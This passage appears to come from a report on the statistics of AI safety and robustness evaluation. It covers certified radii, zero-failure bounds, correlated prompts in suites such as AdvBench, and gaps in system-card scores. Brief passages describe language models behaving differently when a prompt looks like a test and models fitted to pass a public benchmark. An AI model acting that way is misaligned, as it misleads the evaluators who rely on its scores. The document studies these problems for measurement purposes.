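Le and Cao also checked whether the lucky networks stayed lucky on other inputs. They split the 100 digits into the first 50 and the last 50 and compared each network's scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 at every size they tried. They repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, and there the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. (One passage of the paper gives 28.8 for the standard deviation and 0.963 and 0.455 for the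 correlations. The figures here come from its results tables.)

They conclude that a good certified score on one test set may not carry over to another. For Mars, a simpler explanation is that 50 pictures are too few. The Mars scores had standard deviations of only 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six sizes tested, close to the five points that sampling 100 pictures could produce by itself. When networks differ so little, chance can easily reorder them between the halves. The correlation of 0.311 is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The experiment shows that 100 pictures cannot reliably rank these ten networks, but leaves open whether the ranking would become stable with 5,000.

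Le and Cao also compare their standard deviations with the improvements of 2 to 10 percentage points that 11 papers on certified robustness report without confidence intervals. They consider such results "likely unconvincing". That goes too far, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas most of those papers describe training methods designed for certification. In the three repeat runs by Sun and colleagues, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of less than half a point at every radius. The request for confidence intervals is still reasonable, since a reader can't tell from a single run how much the score varies between runs.

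Small test sets are common because certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures at 110 seconds each, which took about 15 hours of computing. The 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use to measure ordinary accuracy would have taken about two months. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no picture among the 500. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.2 points, and a lead of one percentage point is five pictures. If the researchers chose the pictures at random, a subset of this size can support a statement about the average over all classes, but hardly any statement about a particular class.

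### Corrupted pictures

All of these tests used pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) instead certified smoothed classifiers on standard sets of corrupted pictures. These sets contain 15 types of damage, such as fog, blur and digital noise, at five levels of severity.

For a classifier with simple noise training, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.461 on clean pictures and 0.363 on corrupted ones. On ImageNet it fell from 0.600 to 0.256, a loss of 57%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of corruption. Fine-grained corruption, such as noise and compression, reduced the CIFAR-10 average only to 0.435, perhaps because the classifier had trained on noise. Fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast reduced the average to 0.301 on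 CIFAR-10 and 0.155 on ImageNet.

No certificate failed in these tests. A certificate for a clear photograph does not extend to the same scene in fog, because fog changes the picture by far more than the certified radius. For example, raising every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 5% of the full range is an ℓ2 change of 2.8, but at the noise level used in this test, 0.25, no certificate from 100,000 votes can exceed a radius of about 0.95. The foggy picture needs its own certificate, and the classifier often gets a smaller one or gives a wrong answer. The averages do not show which of these two outcomes was more common.

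Sun, Mehra and colleagues reduced the loss by training on pictures with many artificial distortions. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier had an average certified radius of 0.535 on clean pictures and 0.460 on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, the same method gave 0.750 and 0.397, still a drop of nearly half. The clean score does not determine the size of the drop, so a developer who expects fog would have to certify on foggy pictures to know the score there.

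### The same radius in different datasets

The same score at the same radius may be more impressive on one test set than on another. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 cannot be interpreted without knowing how the data are spaced. Depending on the dataset, all of the other samples may lie within that distance of a given picture, or none may.

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two training pictures with different labels. Half that distance is the largest radius that a classifier can certify correctly for both pictures, and it is about 0.37 in MNIST and 0.106 in CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.1 is therefore about a quarter of the maximum for the closest MNIST pair and almost all of it for the closest CIFAR-10 pair.

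The number of pixels also matters. An ℓ2 change of 2, spread evenly over the 784 values of an MNIST digit, shifts each value by about 18 of 255 brightness levels. A typical ImageNet picture has far more values, so the same change shifts each by little more than one level.

Spacing also limits certified accuracy. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. One of their examples is a photograph that looks like a cat but may show a dog from behind.

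Requiring robustness makes the problem worse because it in effect spreads each input's label over its neighbourhood, which creates more conflicts near the border between two classes. This limits certified accuracy however good the training is, and the limit depends on the data and the radius.

On Moons, a two-class dataset generated from known equations, the ceiling was 85.72% for a permitted change of ℓ∞ size 0.15, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at a size of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49%, while the best published score in 2023 was 62.84%. On all four datasets they studied, the ceiling fell as the permitted change grew, and it fell faster on CIFAR-10 than on Moons.

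The CIFAR-10 ceiling is much less certain than the one for Moons, because nobody knows the distribution that CIFAR-10 pictures come from. Zhang and Sun estimated it by spreading each known picture over the space around it. In the training set, the closest pictures with different labels are 27 times 2/255 apart, so neighbourhoods of size 2/255 around differently labelled pictures don't overlap, and the training pictures alone would give no ceiling below 100%. Zhang and Sun reply that real pictures lose information when taken or compressed, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures they re-examined. This is good evidence that the labels are uncertain, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is 67.49%. The comparison between datasets is more reliable than the exact figure. A certified accuracy of 60% may be close to the best possible on one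 dataset and poor on another.

### Certificates for language models

A language model's reference set is a list of prompts, or a rule for generating them, rather than a fixed set of labelled pictures. Researchers have certified quite different things for language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector that screens prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) certifies how often a model responds acceptably to prompts from a distribution that the tester specifies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single prompt.

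| Source | Prompts covered | Where chance enters | What the certificate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Each of 50 harmful prompts, plus every version with up to a certain number of words changed | Random noise added during certification | The smoothed detector's harm score |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | A distribution written by the tester | Random choice of prompts | Probability of an acceptable response |
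| Nazeri and colleagues | One fixed prompt | The model's random choice of words | Probability of a harmful response |

Chen and colleagues adapt randomized smoothing to text. They measure a change to a prompt by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker replaces. To certify a prompt, they make a million noisy copies, in which each token has a 10% chance of being replaced, and average the detector's harm scores. They compute the lowest average that any detector with that score could give after an attacker replaced d tokens. The certified radius is the largest d at which this lowest average stays above the detector's alarm threshold.

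The test used 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens. The certificate covers only the detector's decision to flag a prompt, not what a language model would reply if the prompt got through.

The alarm threshold in these tests was only 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1. On six of their test configurations, Chen and colleagues found that raising it to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero. They set the threshold by running the detector on harmless prompts, but did not independently measure how often it would raise false alarms in use. A buyer would need to know that false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything also has a perfect certificate.

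The average radius also depends heavily on how the prompts are written. Using Llama-3-8B as the detector and a 25% chance of replacing each token, Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within its prompt, which left its meaning unchanged. The average radius was 1.06 for a single copy, 3.26 for two copies and 6.62 for five. An attacker has to damage every copy to hide the meaning, so a longer prompt can tolerate more changes. Someone could therefore report a radius about six times as large for the same detector by choosing wordy test prompts.

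*Lumos* is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The tester builds a graph whose points are, for example, questions or features of a traffic scene, and links those that belong together. The program picks random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. Because it samples each prompt independently from the same distribution, the tester can count the acceptable responses and calculate a range for the true probability of an acceptable response at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The certificate covers every prompt the program could generate, including those it never sampled, which answers one of the objections to fixed lists.

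The tester still decides what the program can generate. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads both pictures and text, gave unsafe or incorrect responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. If a tester wrote a broader program in which one scene in 20 was a rainy right turn, those failures would only guarantee an overall failure rate of at least 4.5%. Both certificates could be correct, but to apply either one to a real car, an engineer would have to know how often the car turns right in the rain and whether the generated scenes resemble what its cameras record.

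Nazeri and colleagues remove the choice of prompts from the calculation by fixing a single prompt, along with the maximum response length, the sampling settings and a judge. They ask how likely a harmful response is. The same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful response the next, because a language model picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities.

Ordinary sampling gives a useful upper bound on the probability of a harmful response only with many samples. In one experiment, a small Llama model received a request for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. None of about 38 sampled responses was harmful, which supports an upper bound of 9.2% at 95% confidence but no lower bound above zero. The paper's method searches the tree of possible responses for harmful branches and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This sum can never exceed the true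 probability, so it is a certain lower bound. In this case it was about 4 in 100 million.

The gap between the two bounds is very wide, and only the upper bound supports a claim of safety. The lower bound proves that the model can fail, which is useful to a developer looking for faults. Even this proof depends on the judge, which in this experiment labeled a response harmful if it named any of three network tools, including when the response began with a warning that hacking is illegal. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the work from one prompt to a distribution of prompts for future research.

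### Fifty statements at 99% confidence

Chen and colleagues calculated a certificate with 99% confidence for each of their 50 prompts. They state that the guarantee is per input, with no correction for the number of prompts. The 99% confidence therefore applies to each certificate separately, not to all 50 together. A reader could easily miss this when "99% confidence" appears beside an average over the 50 prompts.

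Each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky noise. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 50 certificates are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. There is about a 31% chance that exactly one is wrong, and a 9% chance that two or more are. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the testers draw fresh noise for each prompt. It does not require the prompts to be unrelated, because the prompts are fixed and only the noise is random.

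If the testers reused the same noise, the errors could be related in some unknown way. Even then, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so all 50 certificates hold together with at least 50% confidence. The worst case occurs when no two errors can happen at once.

The same arithmetic applies to the 500 pictures that Cohen and colleagues tested. They allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each picture, so the joint confidence that every certificate is valid is about 61% if the errors are independent and at least 50% otherwise. This hardly affects their certified accuracy of 49%, because at most 0.5 wrong certificates are expected among the 500 pictures. Joint confidence matters when someone claims that every item on a list has a valid certificate, as a vendor might say of 50 dangerous requests.

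To claim all 50 certificates with 99% confidence, the testers can divide the allowed error by 50 and certify each prompt at 99.98%. With a million noisy copies, this correction lowers the bounds very little. For a prompt with an average harm score of 0.9, the lower bound would move from about 0.8993 to 0.8989, which would rarely change a radius counted in whole tokens. The corrected claim would still cover only those 50 prompts and their near variants, because the confidence level accounts for the noise but not for the choice of prompts.

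## What does a high pass rate show about inputs that were not tested?

Suppose a language model replies acceptably to all 520 requests in AdvBench. Its developer knows how the model responded to those requests in that test. A claim about similar requests that nobody tried is weaker, because the developer has to treat the 520 as a sample. A claim about the requests that users will send is weaker still, because it also needs the linking assumption.

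### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A pass rate is uncertain even for the tested prompts, because a language model may refuse a request one time and comply the next. Suppose testers send each of n prompts to a model k times, and each prompt has its own probability of getting an acceptable reply. Benchmark accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the n prompts, and generalized accuracy is their average over the wider population of similar prompts.

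Let W be the average variance between replies to the same prompt, and B the variance of the probabilities from one prompt to the next. If the prompts are independent draws from a large population, the measured pass rate has these variances:

- as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, W/(nk)
- as an estimate of generalized accuracy, B/n + W/(nk)

The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because of the extra term, B/n. Repeating the same prompts increases k and shrinks W/(nk), but only adding new prompts shrinks B/n.

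Suppose a model always fails on 25 of 500 prompts and always passes the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is 95% give or take 1.9 percentage points, because another 500 prompts might have included more or fewer of the kind it fails on. A second model that always fails on 35 of the other prompts scores 93%. The first model is certainly better on these 500 prompts, but its lead on the wider population is two points give or take three, so the first model could be worse on that population.

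Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to NIST, some models had a clear lead over others on the benchmark questions but not beyond them. The usual margin of error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy across the wider set of similar questions) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). A statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it required further assumptions.

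In the study, models had the same average score, about 83%, on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic task, they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator who wants to know how models handle such table questions in general therefore gains less from repeated runs and more from new questions.

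It is often unclear what wider population a safety suite represents. AdvBench's 520 requests, for example, were not drawn at random from a list of all harmful requests. The most natural population is the prompts that the same authors might have written by the same method, and any interval computed from the suite applies only to that population.

### No failures in 520 prompts

Let p be the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt drawn from this population. If the prompts are independent, the model passes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

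(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Doctors call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 article, which *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) quotes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications in more than 30 patients.

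Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists know that a standard contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is 12 times the standard agent's risk. Lowering that bound to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

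The bound is not an estimate of the harm rate. A model with no failures in 250 prompts has a bound of 1.2%, and a model with none in 520 has a bound of 0.57%, but the difference comes entirely from the size of the tests. Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which treating the bound as an estimate gave a misleading answer. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000, after some 13,000 babies had tested negative. With a false-positive rate of 3/13,000, the bound from the rule of three, she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With the rate that the authors considered most reasonable, the chance was 5.3%. Overstating the risk of a false alarm had understated the risk of disease. (She turned out to be healthy.)

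Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the test result with what people already know. In the contrast-agent example, they start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they conclude there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. A developer could argue the same way from an earlier model's record. This makes sense for the developer's own decisions, but it will not persuade a regulator who doubts that the two models are alike. The rule of three gives a much weaker result but needs no prior belief about the model.

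A bound for a whole suite does not apply to each part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that regulators require the rule of three when a trial has found no cases of a side effect, and that researchers can also apply it to subgroups such as age groups. If a suite of 520 prompts has 52 for each of ten kinds of harm, a clean result only bounds the harm rate for each kind at 5.6%.

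Most high pass rates include a few failures. One failure in 520 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to 0.91%, and five failures (a 99.0% pass rate) raise it to about 2.0%. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for Claude 2, which failed four of 328 prompts.

These calculations also assume that the developer did not fit the model to the suite. If a developer retrains a model until it passes a public list of prompts, the model may still have a high harm rate on similar prompts.

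### How often a risky model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known harm rate passes without a failure. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of passing 520 independent prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. Kaur calculates the figures for several harm rates and suite sizes:

| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% |
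|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost zero | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies may profit when people think they need more testing. But anyone can check these figures with a calculator.

Seven of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to detect a harm rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to detect a rate of 0.1%. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, a service that answers a million such requests a day would give about 100 harmful replies daily.

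Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is below 1%. Kaur simulated tests of two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With as many prompts as AdvBench, the simulated tests detected the difference 22.6% of the time. With 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, they detected it 18.7% of the time. Across all eight suites, the detection rate ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect the difference 80% of the time.

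These percentages depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. Kaur justifies comparing them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

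### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur also argues that safety benchmarks have some value. For common harms, a clean result can be strong evidence of safety. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. In 520 prompts, testers would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Finding no failures is 13.7 times as likely at the lower rate, so anyone who began with even odds should favour that rate by 13.7 to 1.

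The ratio is [(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ, where p is the higher of the two rates. For exactly one failure, the result is half as likely at the lower rate as the same formula with n − 1 in place of n would give. The table shows how strongly each result favours one rate over the other:

| Harm rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
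| 0.2% or 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that when the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but at 1% both results favour the lower rate, since a single failure is fewer than either rate would produce on average. The higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean result, and in that range neither result is strong evidence. Kaur's more useful finding is that a suite of ordinary size can support a substantial claim about a common harm but almost none about a rare one.

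The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks a given harm rate and half that rate are equally likely. The regulator should then require a clean result that favours the lower rate by 100 to 1. This takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't shift the odds by even a factor of two once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

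If testers reproduce a harmful reply, they have shown that the model can produce it. No number of passed tests can show that it never will, because a model that produces the reply very rarely is nearly as likely to pass as one that never does.

### Prompts that repeat one another

All of these figures treat every prompt as an independent draw. But test suites often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a family of related prompts are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if every prompt in a family gives the same result.

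The effect on precision follows from the variance of a sum. Score each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The total for a family of m prompts has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

because the family contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different prompts, each with covariance ρσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which the relationships between prompts multiply the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 520 prompts in families of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 153.

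Using 153 instead of 520 in the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the families directly. If each family has its own harm rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities), the bound for the same ρ is about 1.2%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would then pass all 520 prompts 77% of the time, up from 59.4%. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, the suite is equivalent to 21 independent prompts, and the bound is about 13%.

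Measured values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from shared templates and about 0.04 for programming tasks taken from the same code repository. If ρ were 0.74, 520 prompts in families of 25 would provide about as much information as 28 independent prompts.

Qiu also measured how much a score varies when testers draw a new set of problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, and 9.24 points with 100 problems from only ten templates. The standard 95% intervals ignored the templates and were about equally wide in both cases, so in the ten-template tests they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Using the textbook design effect, the standard deviation was predicted to grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by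 a factor of 3.5 on problems set aside for checking. The prediction was too low because drawing 100 templates uses up much of a small collection, so the score varies less than it would under the formula. Correcting for this brought the prediction to within 1% of the measured value.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether language models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, is a more extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40. The whole benchmark therefore gives only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

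These examples test skill, but safety suites also contain related prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. For HarmBench, the figure is 16%, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner said many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another said most sentences in BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, reworked the same action.

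The value of ρ depends on whether the model's results are alike, so similar wording alone is not enough to determine it. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used both wording and results in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They ran four sets of attack prompts on two small language models, grouped the prompts by meaning, and used the results to estimate how many groups there were. Counting every prompt separately overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

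The correction can also change a comparison between models. On one set of attacks, the two models had raw scores of 31% and 21%, but corrected scores of 26% and 24%. Part of this change comes from how Llewellyn and colleagues define the average. They give every group of prompts equal weight, however many prompts it contains, so their score describes the typical kind of attack, whereas the raw score describes the typical prompt in the suite. Either weighting may differ from the mix of prompts that attackers send.

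If every reply is acceptable, the results also give no information about ρ, because they look the same whether the prompts are independent or near-copies. The tester has to estimate ρ from other models, or from earlier versions that did fail. Qiu's work suggests this is feasible. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

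### From the suite to the deployment distribution

Without an assumption linking the test distribution Q to the deployment distribution P, passing even a very large suite of independent prompts puts no limit on harm in deployment. The system described earlier always responds harmfully to one class of requests, which is rare in Q but common in P. If that class makes up a share ε of Q and the system answers everything else acceptably, it passes all n prompts with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and n at 520, that is 99.95%. Its harm rate in deployment equals the class's share of P, which could be 95% or more regardless of the test result. A larger n does not help, because ε can be smaller still.

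This can happen only if the class is far more common in deployment than in the test, so one possible linking assumption is a limit on that difference. If no kind of request is more than c times as common under P as under Q, each kind contributes at most c times as much harm, and the harm rate in deployment is at most c times the rate under Q. With a bound of 0.57% on the rate under Q and c = 5, the deployment rate is at most about 2.9%. To justify a value for c, the developer needs to know what requests users send.

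The model must also respond to a request in ordinary use as it did in the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that making a prompt look like a test changes the safety behaviour of openly available language models, though the effect depends on the cues and the judge. It recommends testing pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one resembling a test and the other ordinary use. A large difference in behaviour within these pairs would weaken the assumption that test results carry over to use, even if the suite contained exactly the right requests.

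Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two methods of measuring text similarity gave nearly the same results. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the user messages. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the user messages, so a test suite's similarity to one of them is weak evidence that the suite resembles deployment.

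These user messages represent ordinary use, and a suite of harmful requests should look different from them. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure this. The distance also does not show whether the harm rate is higher or lower in deployment than in the test. Most people who ask a chatbot for recipes or help with spreadsheets will never send anything like an AdvBench prompt, so the harm rate across all traffic may be far below the rate on the suite, though it may be far above it among determined attackers.

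### A bound for the untested share

A developer who knows roughly how much of the traffic the suite leaves out can calculate a limit. Suppose a share u of deployment requests resembles nothing in the suite, and the harm rate on the rest is at most b. In the worst case, every reply to the untested share is harmful, so

harm rate in deployment ≤ (1 − u) × b + u

Suppose a suite contains only English prompts, and 5% of the requests in deployment are in other languages. With b = 0.57% and u = 5%, the harm rate is at most about 5.5%. Nearly all of that limit comes from the untested 5%. A clean result on ten times as many English prompts would lower the limit only to about 5.1%, and no amount of English testing could bring it below 5%.

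Testing the missing part helps much more. Suppose the developer adds 100 prompts drawn independently from the requests in other languages, and the model passes them all. To keep 95% confidence in the combined claim, the developer can calculate each bound at 97.5%. This gives 0.71% for the English requests and 3.6% for the others, and the overall limit becomes

0.95 × 0.71% + 0.05 × 3.6% ≈ 0.85%

The extra 100 prompts lower the limit from 5.5% to less than 1%.

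The weak point is u, the share of requests that the suite does not cover. A developer can estimate it for ordinary users from past traffic, but it can rise quickly if attackers discover that the model complies in a language the suite omits. If such requests rise from 5% of traffic to half, the original limit rises from 5.5% to just over 50%, even though the model and its pass rate have not changed.

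*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests building test sets from previous usage or a small trial release, which should keep the untested share low. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small set to the worst ones likely to appear among billions. This could reveal a rare danger that a count of failures would miss. The extrapolation still assumes that past queries represent future ones, which is easier to defend for ordinary requests than for attacks nobody has tried.

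## How far does one model's safety score move when the test changes?

In April 2026 OpenAI published two figures for how often its language model GPT-5.5 breaks the company's harassment policy. On a set of difficult conversations, 17.8% of the model's replies broke the policy. OpenAI estimated that in ordinary use an automated check would flag about 0.056% of replies as possible violations. The rate on the difficult set is more than 300 times as high.

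Both figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The 17.8% comes from a difficult set that OpenAI built around cases its existing models had handled poorly, and the company warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. For the 0.056%, OpenAI took anonymized conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment, which probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI calls the traffic estimate experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but the bias would have to be enormous to close the gap. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will see a harassing reply needs a figure like the 0.056%, while the 17.8% is more useful for judging how the model responds when a conversation turns hostile.

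OpenAI also tested replies about self-harm on fixed conversations and on simulated ones, in which a program plays a difficult user and responds to the model. GPT-5.5 scored 95.9% on the fixed conversations and 93.7% on the simulated ones. OpenAI scored only the final reply in each fixed conversation but every model message in the simulated ones. This means 6.3% of the messages in the simulated conversations were unacceptable, and the share of those conversations with at least one unacceptable message is probably higher.

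### Older and harder prompts

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic scored four of its models on an older prompt set and an experimental, harder one. The older set has about 6,000 handwritten prompts, which Anthropic ran in seven languages. The harder set has 140,000 machine-generated prompts, all in English. Half are harmful requests, many worded to make the intent less explicit. The rest are harmless requests on sensitive topics, often with a long justification or an academic framing.

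Anthropic's headline figures show Opus 4.6 giving harmless replies to 99.64% of the harmful requests in the older set and 99.18% in the harder one. But the older figure covers all seven languages. In English alone the model scored 99.11% on the older set, so the apparent drop disappears. These are the English results for all four models:

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, older set | Harder set | Refusals of harmless requests, older set | Harder set |
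|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Rewording the harmful requests moved no model by more than 0.4 percentage points. Adding detail to the harmless ones made Sonnet 4.5 refuse about 200 times as often and reversed the ranking. Sonnet 4.5 went from joint best to worst, and Opus 4.6 from worst to best. (Opus 4.6 had some help, because only the older set includes questions about high-yield explosives, a topic on which it was more cautious.)

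Anthropic traced the difference to how Sonnet 4.5 treats elaborate background in a request. In one example, a user claiming to be a medical student described an upcoming presentation at length and asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as an attempt to seem legitimate and declined, while Opus 4.6 answered. A buyer whose staff tend to explain their requests at length would have learned very little from the older score of 0.04%.

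### Scores in seven languages

Scores on the older set also varied by language. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies least often in English, at 99.11%, and most often in Arabic, at 99.87%, so harmful replies were almost seven times as common in English as in Arabic. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, scored highest in English, at 98.60%, and lowest in Korean, at 97.09%. The order of the languages therefore depends on the model, and a developer can't assume that English results are the best case or the worst.

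Anthropic calls these differences minimal but doesn't give a margin of error for each language. Its margin for Opus 4.6 over all seven languages is 0.05 points. If the replies are spread evenly across the languages, the margin for a single language is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. The gap between English and Arabic is therefore probably real, but the 0.03-point gap between Chinese and Russian could easily be chance.

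Opus 4.6 may score better in Arabic partly because it is more cautious with all Arabic requests. It refused 1.09% of harmless requests in Arabic and 0.37% in English. A model that refuses more of everything will score better on harmful requests even if it is no better at telling them from harmless ones. All seven languages are major ones, so the figures are weak evidence about how the model behaves in smaller languages.

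### What happens to a suite after models catch up

A test suite is saturated when most new models score close to 100%. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing its standard set of disallowed requests, because recent models were nearly perfect on it and the scores no longer showed incremental changes. OpenAI had already added a harder set with longer conversations, on which an existing model, o4-mini, scored only 72.4% for threatening hate content. A year later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI dropped two more saturated tests, which measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

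Saturation may mean that models have become safer, or that they have learned the suite. Suppose a model's training included prompts like a share m of the suite, and it now passes all of those. If it passes a share a of unfamiliar prompts, then

pass rate = m + (1 − m) × a

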